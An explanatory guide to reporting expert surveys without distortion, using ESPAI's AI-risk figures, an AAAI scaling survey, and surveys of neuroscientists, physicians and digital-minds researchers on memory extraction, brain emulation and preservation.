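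A question that names extinction has the opposite weakness, because it suggests an idea that respondents might not have raised themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told Scientific American that he read the ESPAI questions and declined to take part because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies to such complaints that half of respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up. That reduces the problem for those respondents, but a list of risks still suggests ideas to them.

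### "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction"

In April 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A month earlier, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had cited the same result in the *New York Times* and compared it to boarding an aeroplane after half of its engineers have warned of a 10% chance of a crash.

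The journalist Sundin soon objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, accusing Tegmark, Harris and Harari of repeating a false claim. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who criticised ESPAI's choice of venues), also checked the claim and was not convinced.

The claim goes back to the 2022 ESPAI, which had three questions on the subject:

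| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | What it implies about "half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | no more than half gave 10% or more |
| human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 162 | 10% | at least half gave 10% or more |
| an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 559 | 5% | 48% gave 10% or more |

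"Half" is exactly right for the second question, approximately right for the third, and wrong for the first, even though the first covers every disaster the second does, and others. The second question's higher result may be due to chance, since different people answered the first two questions, or mentioning loss of control may have made disaster easier to imagine.

The claim is based on fewer people's answers than it suggests. AI Impacts invited 4,271 authors from two machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. The *New York Times* essay reported "half" of over 700 people, but only 162 answered the question with the 10% median, so "half" was about 81 people.

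Only 162 of the 738 respondents answered the question because most were never shown it, though some critics concluded that they had skipped it. AI Impacts explains that it shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it can ask more questions, and that in 2023 an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The 162 were therefore a fair sample of the 738, with a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way. Calling the respondents "AI researchers" without qualification is a more serious problem, since five out of six invited authors didn't reply.

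Tegmark's version also dropped "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent could answer 10% out of concern that people will survive but lose control of their future, while giving extinction itself almost no chance. The aeroplane comparison makes the number seem more reliable than it is, because aircraft engineers can draw on tests and accident records, but nobody has records of advanced AI causing extinction.

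So Sundin's title goes too far in the other direction. About half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more on one version of the question, and nearly half did on another. This is good evidence that some people in the field take the risk seriously, but poor evidence that the risk is actually 10%. AI Impacts sees showing that researchers have such concerns as one of the survey's main uses.

The claim also needs a date. In 2023, with 2,704 answers, the share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome was 38%. For three questions that mentioned extinction or disempowerment directly, it was between 41% and 51%, so writers who still say "half" are quoting the top of that range. In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe these respondents as giving "greater than" 10%. That must be a slip for "at least", because no question had a median above 10%, so no majority can have answered more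 than that.

### "76% think scaling won't lead to AGI"

In March 2025, the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The technology site Futurism reported this as a finding that most AI researchers think the industry is pouring billions into a dead end.

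The question didn't mention money, and a company can earn a return on larger models that fall short of AGI, so someone can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still think the investment is sound. The question also covered only one route to AGI, scaling alone. Someone might give that route a 20% chance of success but give scaling combined with new methods a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2035. That person would be among the 76% despite having a short timeline.

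O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable by any route. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

The AAAI survey also left unclear what counts as "current approaches". Companies were already using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, which some respondents may have counted as scaling and others as a new method. If AGI arrives through much larger models and a dozen new training techniques, both sides will be able to claim they were right.

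Progress since then has been faster than many experts expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. Later scores could be lower because the problems change, but the institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

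*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, says that by late 2026 it was very hard to find a concrete task that researchers were sure AI wouldn't do soon. It adds that academics generally remain a bit more cautious about speculation. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the 76% figure is a poor guide to current opinion.

These developments are strong evidence against the "dead end" reading. They don't strictly refute the original answer, because the newer models' abilities come from new training methods as well as scale. A writer who uses the figure now should give its date and say that it refers to scaling alone. To learn what researchers think today, the AAAI would have to repeat the question and specify whether reinforcement learning counts as a current approach.

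### How grouping the answers creates a majority

A question with five answer options can have several majorities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. "Much slower" got 5%, "somewhat slower" 30%, "current speed" 27%, "somewhat faster" 23% and "much faster" 16%. (Rounding brings the total to 101%.)

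| What a headline could claim | Answers added together | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most don't want AI to speed up | much slower, somewhat slower, current speed | 62% |
| Most don't want AI to slow down | current speed, somewhat faster, much faster | 66% |
| Most want little or no change | somewhat slower, current speed, somewhat faster | 80% |
| The most popular choice is to slow down somewhat | somewhat slower | 30% |

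The majority in each of the first three rows includes the people who chose "current speed". Without them, neither side has a majority, since 35% prefer slower progress and 39% prefer faster. A report can avoid misleading readers only by printing all five percentages.

Even the word "prefer" needs care, because the question assumed that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. A respondent could answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose a law that slows down only one country. A question with a different starting point also divides respondents differently. Tech Brew reports that four in ten of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% took the opposite view. The four in ten could easily include people happy with the current speed, so they can't all be counted as wanting a slowdown.

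### What to say about a minority

Readers need to know how large a minority is, how far its answers are from the median, what its reasons are, and whether its members come mainly from one group. In 2025, for example, LEAP's panel estimated the probability that by 2040 AI will substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

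The median expert gave 60%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The summary "experts think it more likely than not" would describe the median but omit the quarter of the panel who thought it clearly unlikely. From these figures, between 25% and 50% of the experts gave less than an even chance. The exact share would be more useful, but calculating it requires the individual answers.

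Every panel has a top and a bottom quarter, even if almost everybody says 60%, so the two quarters aren't necessarily opposing camps. The distance between them shows how much the experts disagree. Quartiles of 58% and 62% would have meant that the experts nearly agreed, but 30% and 81% are far enough apart to justify different decisions. It helps to express the distance in terms readers care about. On another LEAP question, the median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25% of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts expected at least 50%, and a quarter expected 10% or less. For a drug company, AI would be a useful tool at 10%, but at 50% it would rival the company's whole research department.

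Reasons are harder to summarise fairly. LEAP's panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds, so a writer can find a quotation to support almost any view. It is better to report the minority's most common reason, and how many people gave it, than the most striking one. Some reasons are also more informative about the technology than others. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces academics' caution partly to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. Caution learned from past embarrassment is mostly a professional habit, so a low probability based on it is weaker evidence about AI than one based on robots' repeated failure at a particular task.

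It matters whether the minority is concentrated in one field. Suppose 20 experts on a panel of 100 think household robots will arrive much later than the others do. If 18 of the 20 are among the panel's 25 roboticists, then 72% of the roboticists disagree with the majority, compared with about 3% of everyone else. "Four out of five experts expect household robots soon" would be accurate but misleading. The roboticists may know something the others don't, or they may share a blind spot, but readers should be told about their disagreement either way.

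Often a minority view doesn't belong to a distinct group of experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on LEAP's first questions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. Searching for a subgroup after seeing the results is therefore risky, since enough comparisons are likely to turn one up. In ESPAI, too, concern about extinction appears in several parts of the field. AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the risk was at least 5% among people in industry and in academia, and among those who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia.

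### Giving a small minority too much space

Reports can give minority views too much weight. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed and disagreed with various statements. Some also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments made people worse at telling near-agreement from real division, even though they had the numbers in front of them. Quoting both sides at equal length can therefore mislead readers even when the report also prints the split, such as "95% to 5%".

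The space each view gets should roughly match its share of the panel. If 95% of a panel expect a technology before 2100 and 5% don't, the 5% need a sentence giving their share and main reason, not half the article. A very small minority may not be a real one, as with the 7% of scientists in Vickers and colleagues' survey who didn't agree that a virus causes COVID-19. Before building a story on a minority of that size, it is worth checking whether its members gave reasons and whether their other answers make sense.

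Reporting the full range of answers is a less obvious form of the same mistake. "Estimates ranged from 0% to 100%" gives two people as much prominence as everyone else combined. Unlike quartiles, the range also tends to widen as more people answer, so a survey of 2,000 researchers will look more divided than a survey of 20 from the same field.

Press coverage is a bad guide to how large a minority is. In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The headline of Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, refers to several researchers, but the summary below it is about one who quit. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered warnings from nine experts. This shows that such researchers exist, but they could be nine out of ten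 or nine out of 10,000. The claim that AI "could" kill everyone is also weak, since a researcher who sees a 1% chance of it would have to agree.

Open letters can also be misreported. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote that over 1,250 AI researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development", but *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter they signed, asks only for the tools to slow it down. Fortune (2026) avoided this mistake by quoting the request.

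ESPAI found that more than a third of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, so it would be just as wrong to dismiss worried researchers as a small fringe.

### A model paragraph

Here is how one might report the 2023 result on the effects of advanced AI:

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of the people they reached took part. Assuming that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least 10%. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely also gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. When asked more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment,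 between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

The paragraph gives the majority first and the minority right after, with the condition, the population and the response rate. It leaves out "only", "as many as" and "a staggering", which influence how readers feel about a number before they have thought about it.

### Phrases and what they require

| Phrase | What has to be true |
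|---|---|
| "Experts agree that..." | Nearly all of them accept the same stated claim, by a threshold set in advance. |
| "Most AI researchers believe..." | More than half of respondents think the claim more likely than not, and there is good reason to think that non-respondents are similar. Otherwise, write "most respondents". |
| "Half of researchers give at least 10%" | The median is at least 10% on the question described. Give the year and the number who answered that question. |
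| "The median expert expects..." | The middle answer is as stated. This doesn't show that anyone else shares it. |
| "Experts are divided" | Sizeable groups give clearly different answers. If each expert is simply unsure, write "experts are uncertain". |
| "A minority thinks..." | The survey counted them. Give the share and their distance from the median. |
| "AI researchers say..." | More than one researcher says so. For one person, use the name. |
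| "The people building AI believe..." | Someone has surveyed the staff of AI companies, and most of them hold the view. |
| "More than 1,000 researchers call for..." | They signed a text that asks for exactly this, and they are researchers. |
| "Researchers fear..." | The question was about worry. A probability of 5% doesn't show how someone feels about it. |
| "Up to 51%..." | Several versions of the question exist and this is the highest result. Give the lowest too. |
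| "Most oppose faster progress" | More than half chose options that reject it. People who chose "current speed" may oppose slower progress just as much. |
| "A growing number of experts..." | At least two comparable surveys asked the same question, and the share rose by more than the sampling error. |

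## A full example: what neuroscientists said about memory and brain emulation

In 2025, several websites reported that about 40% of neuroscientists think it will one day be possible to extract memories from preserved brains or upload a brain to a computer. In the survey behind these reports, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists for probabilities, and the median answer was about 40%. That result doesn't show what share of neuroscientists think these things will be possible. The survey is small and well documented, so readers can follow it from the invitations to the headlines.

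### Who asked and who answered

Between August and October 2024, the team invited two groups to take the survey. The first was researchers who study engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The team found them mainly by searching a database of medical papers. The second was everyone whose email address appeared with an abstract in the 2022 to 2024 booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

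| | Engram researchers | COSYNE authors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working addresses | 273 | 3,830 | 4,103 |
| Started the survey | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) | 312 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 25 (9.2%) | 205 (5.4%) | 230 (5.6%) |
| Payment for about 20 minutes | $75 | $20 | |

The "312 neuroscientists" in the paper and the press include everyone who started the survey, but only 230 answered every mandatory question. The team found no significant differences in age, education, publications or research approach between people who finished and those who answered only the questions about themselves. This is mildly reassuring, but the team couldn't compare the two groups' opinions because the people who left that early hadn't given any.

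COSYNE authors made up 89% of those who finished the survey, so "neuroscientists" here mostly means people interested in computation and neural systems. Researchers from other conferences might give different answers, as the paper acknowledges. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so an interest in uploading brains is unlikely to have drawn many people to take part.

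All three authors have connections with brain preservation, the storage of brains after death in the hope of future revival. They disclose in the preprint that Andrew McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation and that Emil Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, which sells preservation. A grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association whose board included Kendziorra, supported the survey. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. The authors published the questionnaire and the full set of answers for others to check. Their interests don't make the results wrong, but the authors chose the wording, so it deserves a close look.

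### A question that begins with an answer

The survey was designed to test a claim by Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues (2016) in *What is memory?*, a set of short contributions by leading researchers. They wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that the brain stores memories in specific groups of synapses, the connections between neurons. They based this on their own judgement of the field rather than a poll. The article's abstract calls the mechanism of memory "one of the great unsolved problems of biology".

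Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues first told respondents that "some neuroscientists have suggested" that most of the information in long-term memories probably lies in the patterns of connections and the strengths of synapses, although molecular details "play a role". They cited *What is memory?* as an example. They then asked how far respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than "molecular or subcellular details".

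The blog post *New Poll Suggests About 29% of Neuroscientists Doubt the Synaptic Memory Theory* (2025) lists the number of people who gave each answer:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 51 | 22.2% |
| Agree | 111 | 48.3% |
| Not sure | 37 | 16.1% |
| Disagree | 26 | 11.3% |
| Strongly disagree | 5 | 2.2% |

The published figure for agreement is 70.5%. (It appears to be the sum of the two rounded percentages, since 162 out of 230 is 70.4%.)

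The wording may have raised this figure in several ways. People tend to agree with statements that a survey puts to them, especially when they have no firm view. Respondents also read that fellow neuroscientists held this view, with a citation supporting it but none for anyone who disagreed. The concession about molecular details also makes agreement easier, because someone who thinks those details matter can still agree. The blog post also objects to an earlier page of the questionnaire, which described memories as "embedded within the complex network structure of the brain".

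The statement is vague. Some respondents wrote that they weren't sure how to read "primarily". The contrast between synaptic strengths and molecular details is also blurred, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptor molecules. The statement also differs slightly from the 2016 claim that the team wanted to test. A researcher who thinks that specific synapses store memories, but that molecules inside those synapses hold most of the information, would accept the 2016 claim and reject the survey's statement.

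Even so, the wording probably didn't create the majority. Agreement would fall below half only if at least 48 of the 162 people who agreed, or 30% of them, answered a neutral question differently. The same respondents were also quite willing to reject another statement in the same agree-or-disagree format, about reading memories from a snapshot of the brain. It is less certain that agreement would stay near 70% with neutral wording.

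A future survey could measure the effect by showing the opening sentence to a random half of respondents. With 115 people in each half, the difference would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so only a large effect would show up. A more neutral question would list the candidates, including changes in how easily neurons fire, in random order and ask which holds most of the information. It would also offer "several about equally" and "don't know" as answers.

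The blog's title makes the opposite mistake from the one it criticises. Its 29% combines the 31 people who disagreed with the statement (13% of respondents) with the 37 who weren't sure. The blogger doubts that brains store memories at all, but disagreement with the statement doesn't support that view, because someone who thinks molecules inside neurons store memories would also disagree.

### Where the agreement stops

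Only 45.6% of respondents agreed that it would be theoretically possible to read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of an entire brain, including its biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed. At least 57 of the 230 respondents therefore accepted that memories lie mainly in connections and synaptic strengths but didn't accept that one could read a memory from the snapshot. If connections and synaptic strengths hold memories, though, a complete record of a brain's structure should contain them.

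These answers can be consistent, because storing information is different from being able to read it. A hard drive holds a photograph even if nobody knows the file format. When the team asked what else might be needed besides the snapshot, allowing more than one answer, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Some of these respondents may think that structure holds the memory but decoding it requires observing the brain at work, while others may think that the activity itself is part of the memory.

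The team also asked how detailed the snapshot would have to be. Most respondents thought it would have to include the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Details at the scale of atoms or smaller were the only ones a majority said could be ignored. The survey could therefore support two headlines that seem to conflict, "Most neuroscientists say memory doesn't lie in molecular details" and "Most neuroscientists say reading a memory means measuring molecules."

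Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where scientists know that each group of three DNA letters specifies a building block of a protein. Nobody knows the equivalent unit for memory. Most respondents placed long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons, but they didn't agree on which physical features one would have to measure to read them. The 70.5% figure is also just short of the 75% agreement that Delphi studies typically require for consensus.

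### What the 40% refers to

The team then asked for probabilities. One question was about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals and then cools it for storage. This preserves the brain's fine structure but stops all activity.

| What respondents had to assume | What they gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation has successfully preserved a brain | the brain keeps enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, in theory | 41% |
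| a detailed static map of one animal's brain, with activity recordings from other members of its species | someone could in theory create an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
| a static map of one animal's brain, with recordings from that animal's own brain cells | the same | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives "around 40%" for extracting memories from a static snapshot of brain structure. This is the 41% figure for the preserved brain, rounded. The question about an ideal snapshot measured agreement, so it produced no probability.

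The 41% also depends on generous assumptions. Respondents had to assume that the procedure had worked under ideal conditions and that the brain would stay preserved indefinitely, and they judged only whether decoding would be possible in theory. Real brains often deteriorate before anyone can preserve them. If only half of real preservations came close to the ideal, and the others kept nothing useful, the chance would drop to about 20%, before allowing for accidents in storage or the possibility that nobody ever develops the technology.

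The first two medians are surprisingly close, since emulating an animal's behavior requires far more of its memories than decoding one or two of them does. The emulation question added recordings from other animals, which might make up for this. But respondents may also have treated both questions as being about whether this sort of thing could work at all, and so answered them similarly.

The rise from 40% to 62% is more informative. Recordings from the animal's own brain provide evidence of how that brain behaves without adding to what the preserved structure contains, so the rise suggests that many respondents doubt structure alone is enough.

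### Two peaks and a median between them

Answers about the preserved brain bunched near 10% and near 75%, so the median of 41% falls between the two groups. A statistical test for more than one peak gave a p-value of 0.011, which means, roughly, that answers with only one peak would look this divided about 1% of the time. The paper calls this "some evidence" of two peaks, which is reasonable for one test on about 230 answers.

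The median is also unstable because few people answered near it. It was 50% among COSYNE authors and 30% among engram researchers. Adding about 25 engram researchers to about 205 COSYNE authors lowered the overall median to 41%.

Many neuroscientists in this survey gave brain preservation little chance of working, and many others thought it would probably work, so someone deciding whether to pay for it could be misled by taking 41% as the typical neuroscientist's estimate. People who gave low probabilities for the preserved brain also tended to doubt that anyone could read a memory from a static snapshot (a correlation of 0.47) or create an emulation of an animal without recordings from that animal (0.52). The disagreement therefore seems to be largely about whether structure alone is enough, which experiments on small animals could help settle.

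Respondents also predicted what other neuroscientists would answer. These predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with their own answers, the strongest relationship in the survey. People who gave higher probabilities mostly expected others to give higher ones too. A journalist who asks one neuroscientist what the field thinks will therefore mostly learn that person's own view.

According to the abstract, expertise didn't significantly influence views on extracting memories from brain structure, which is accurate but easy to misread as evidence that expertise makes no difference. The 20-point gap between engram researchers and COSYNE authors wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), but only 25 engram researchers finished the survey, so even a real gap of that size could easily fail to reach significance. People who rated themselves as more expert on memory storage also gave slightly lower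 probabilities of creating an emulation without the animal's own recordings. Memory specialists may well be more sceptical than their colleagues, but the survey was too small to tell.

Timing could explain part of the gap. The paper suggests that a recent computer model of the fruit fly brain, which partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour, may have made respondents more optimistic. *Nature* published the model in October 2024, the month COSYNE authors took the survey. The engram researchers had finished by 20 September, though some had probably already heard of the model.

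### Dates for a worm, a mouse and a human

The team asked when there will have been a whole brain emulation of at least one roundworm (the species *C. elegans*), one mouse and one human. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. These are the medians:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

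Each row shows roughly how unsure a middle respondent is, and says nothing about how far respondents differ from one another.

The dates are also less exact than they seem, because people had to choose from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who thought of 2112 or 2135 had to choose 2125. The latest year on the list was 2200, even for someone who thought of 2400, so the 90% date for a human emulation may be far too early. A small change in opinion among people near the middle of the human forecast could move the median from 2125 to 2095. All three questions also named a probability and asked for a year, the form that gives earlier dates in surveys of AI researchers.

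Offering "Never" as an answer was a good decision, but the paper doesn't explain how the medians treat it. "Never" should count as later than 2200. The paper reports that 10.3% of respondents gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable. Leaving out just these people would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the whole group, and more people probably answered "Never" for the 50% and 90% dates.

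The 90% date for a human emulation is hard to reconcile with the earlier answers. The median date by which respondents were 90% confident of a human emulation was 2200, but their median estimate of the chance that an emulation reproducing an animal's memories was possible even in theory, with the best data on offer, was only 62%. An event can't be more likely to happen than to be possible. Each respondent could still have been consistent, since the medians come from separate questions, but only if almost everyone in the more optimistic half put the theoretical chance at 90% or more.

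Respondents may have thought of other ways to create an emulation, or counted a copy that lacks the person's memories as one. Counting such a copy would be a loose reading, since the survey defined an emulation as indistinguishable in behaviour from the original brain. The medians may also leave out the people who answered "Never", or the question "by which year?" may have led people to assume that emulation would happen eventually. Someone could use the published answers to check how many individuals contradicted themselves.

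### The dates beside the state of the field

Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, summarises the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, which he led. The report helps show how much work remains:

| Species | Neurons | Share of neurons recorded at once, at best | Complete wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | 50% | yes |
| Fruit fly | over 100,000 | 1% | yes |
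| Mouse | about 70 million | 2% | no |
| Human | tens of billions | about 0% | no |

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986. Digital versions of the worm move, but Schons describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. If the median forecast of 2045 is right, an emulation will arrive 59 years after the diagram.

The mouse forecast implies a much faster pace. Researchers in the McGovern Institute's more recent article, *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, estimate that a mouse wiring diagram will take another 10 to 15 years. An emulation by 2065 would then follow the diagram by about 25 years. That is less than half the gap for the worm, though a mouse brain has more than 200,000 times as many neurons. This isn't impossible, since methods that work for the worm and the fly may carry over. Money is also a constraint,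 since mapping a mouse brain would cost over $70 billion today at the guide's figure of more than $1,000 per neuron.

The guide is more pessimistic about recordings. Schons writes that, on current trends, recording a whole mouse brain may not happen until late this century, "if at all". This conflicts with the 2065 date only if an emulation needs such recordings, rather than just the brain's structure and a sample of recordings.

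Researchers don't agree on what would count as success. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who told the McGovern Institute about his work on wiring diagrams, says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Some survey respondents also commented that they weren't sure what counted as an emulation. A respondent who pictured a simulated worm that crawls convincingly would give an earlier date than one who pictured a simulation with a particular worm's memories. A better question would describe a test, such as whether the emulation avoids a smell that the original worm had learned to avoid.

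Davy Deng, another doctoral student at the institute, argues that the failure to emulate the worm shows that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection, which a preserved brain might retain, and imaging of the whole animal as it behaves, which requires a live animal. The failure is therefore evidence against the view that the diagram is sufficient, but it doesn't show whether the missing information is structural.

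The McGovern Institute quotes only six people, all in one institute and most of them from two laboratories. Deng's experience shows the risk of drawing conclusions from so few. He says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, but that in Boston he tends to get suspicious looks.

### How a probability became a headcount

Futurism reported that "about 40 percent of those surveyed" think it will be possible to extract memories from preserved brains. It also presented the survey's dates for brain emulation, 2045 for roundworms and 2125 for humans, as dates for recovering memories from the dead. The survey question was when an emulation of any roundworm, mouse or human would exist, and the animal or person emulated could be alive when scientists record the brain.

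BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain* quotes the paper's sentence about the median correctly. The article's next paragraph claims that "40 percent of the neuroscientists also predicted" uploading that would include a person's consciousness. The survey's definition of an emulation covered a brain's causal structure and behaviour but didn't mention consciousness.

Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* did better, describing 40% as the median probability and mentioning the wide range of answers. But it reports that 70% of neuroscientists agree on a "physical, molecular record" of memory, although the statement they agreed with played down molecular details. Its subheading also refers to a "near-consensus" that memory has a physical basis, which the survey assumed.

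The confusion between a 40% probability and 40% of neuroscientists may have started with the researchers. Gizmodo quotes Zeleznikow-Johnston telling the website IFLScience that the 40% isn't full consensus but is "a substantial chunk of neuroscientists who think there's a very real chance". A substantial number do think so, since many answers were near 75%, but a reader could easily conclude that the chunk is 40%.

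With a median of 41%, the share who thought extraction more likely than not could be well below 40% or as high as half. A reporter who wanted a number of people could have counted them in the published answers. A correct sentence using the median would be:

The median neuroscientist in the survey gave a 41% chance that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but many answered near 10% and many near 75%.

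For emulation, one could write, "The median respondent expected a 50% chance of a human brain emulation by about 2125 and a 10% chance by about 2075."

### Doctors on preserving the dying

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a later survey by the same three researchers. In October 2025, 334 American physicians answered it through Sermo, a website for verified healthcare professionals. The survey asked the doctors to imagine that staff had preserved a patient's brain within minutes of cardiac arrest, and that scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses. The median doctor gave a 25.5% chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, such that revival "may be technologically possible" one day.

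The doctors also rated how plausible it was that preservation could allow some form of revival. Of the 334, 27.9% chose "somewhat" or "very" plausible and 47.0% chose "somewhat" or "very" implausible. The share who chose plausible (27.9%) is close to the median probability (25.5%) only by chance.

This survey has no ordinary response rate because doctors found it through Sermo's website or optional emails, and nobody knows how many saw it and ignored it. Of the 598 who responded, 208 had to stop because the quota for their specialty was full, and the team excluded 41 more for finishing the 15-minute survey in under three minutes. Unlike the invitation to neuroscientists, this one mentioned preservation after death in its title, so doctors' fascination with the subject or aversion to it could have affected whether they took part.

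Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the doctors' 25.5% with the neuroscientists' 40%. The doctors' question was harder to satisfy, because it required a significant amount of memory and personality instead of "at least some" memories, and it added the possibility of revival. The gap therefore doesn't show that doctors are more sceptical. The paper also describes the neuroscientists as estimating how likely preservation was to be compatible with a method of revival. They had estimated how likely it was that someone could decode memories or create an emulation, and whether either amounts to reviving a person is a separate question.

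The paper then compares the 25.5%, a guess about whether a brain would keep information, with measured results from emergency medicine, such as the 22.0% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The authors acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but the comparison still makes preservation sound much better tested than it is.

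They also argue that the low estimate shows that respondents weren't simply agreeing with whatever the survey put to them. This is weak evidence, because a tendency to agree affects responses to statements more than percentage estimates. That tendency could still have raised other results, such as the share of respondents who would allow blood thinners for dying patients to improve preservation (70.7%).

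Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* reports a median of 72% for neurosurgeons. But the paper states that the medians for the different specialties ranged from about 20% to 30%, and that the sample was too small to detect differences between them. Both can't be right if they refer to the same question. Anyone who wants to repeat the 72% should first check it against the individual answers, and report how many neurosurgeons took part, which the survey's quota capped at 40.

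### Brain emulations among digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents included digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

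They asked about brain simulations, including whole brain emulations, in two ways:

| Type of system | Chance that it could have experiences, in principle | Chance that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as computers with brain-like hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind, ever | | 20% |

All the figures are medians, so the last column doesn't have to add up to 100%. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but doubted that they would arrive first. Some wrote that emulation won't come soon and pointed to the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that fell short of its ambitious goals.

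The 15% is the chance that a brain emulation becomes a digital mind before any other kind of system does, not the chance that anyone will ever emulate a brain. An expert who is certain that a human brain will be emulated in 2100, but expects a conscious language model in 2040, should answer 0%.

The questionnaire in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gives emulations of "human or animal brains" as examples of brain simulations, but it covers only minds that can be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human. An emulated roundworm would presumably not qualify, and an emulated mouse might not either. Before they could go on, respondents had to pick out which of four imaginary systems counted as digital minds. The neuroscientists' survey could have borrowed this useful check for the word "emulation".

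Caviola and Saad also report a median 50% chance of a digital mind by 2050, 75 years before the neuroscientists' date of 2125 for a human emulation. The two dates may not conflict, because most of the probability for 2050 presumably comes from machine learning systems. The survey gives no separate date for emulations, but respondents' comments suggest that they would roughly agree with the neuroscientists that human emulation is a long way off.

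Several of the neuroscientists said that AI could speed up emulation. ESPAI's combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047. Such machines could also do neuroscience, so it would be surprising if a human emulation took another 78 years. The neuroscientists may expect slower progress in AI than AI researchers do, or they may think that brain scanning and animal experiments will remain slow whoever runs them. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the survey and asking for the emulation date twice, once assuming that machines can do every task by 2050 and once assuming that they can't.

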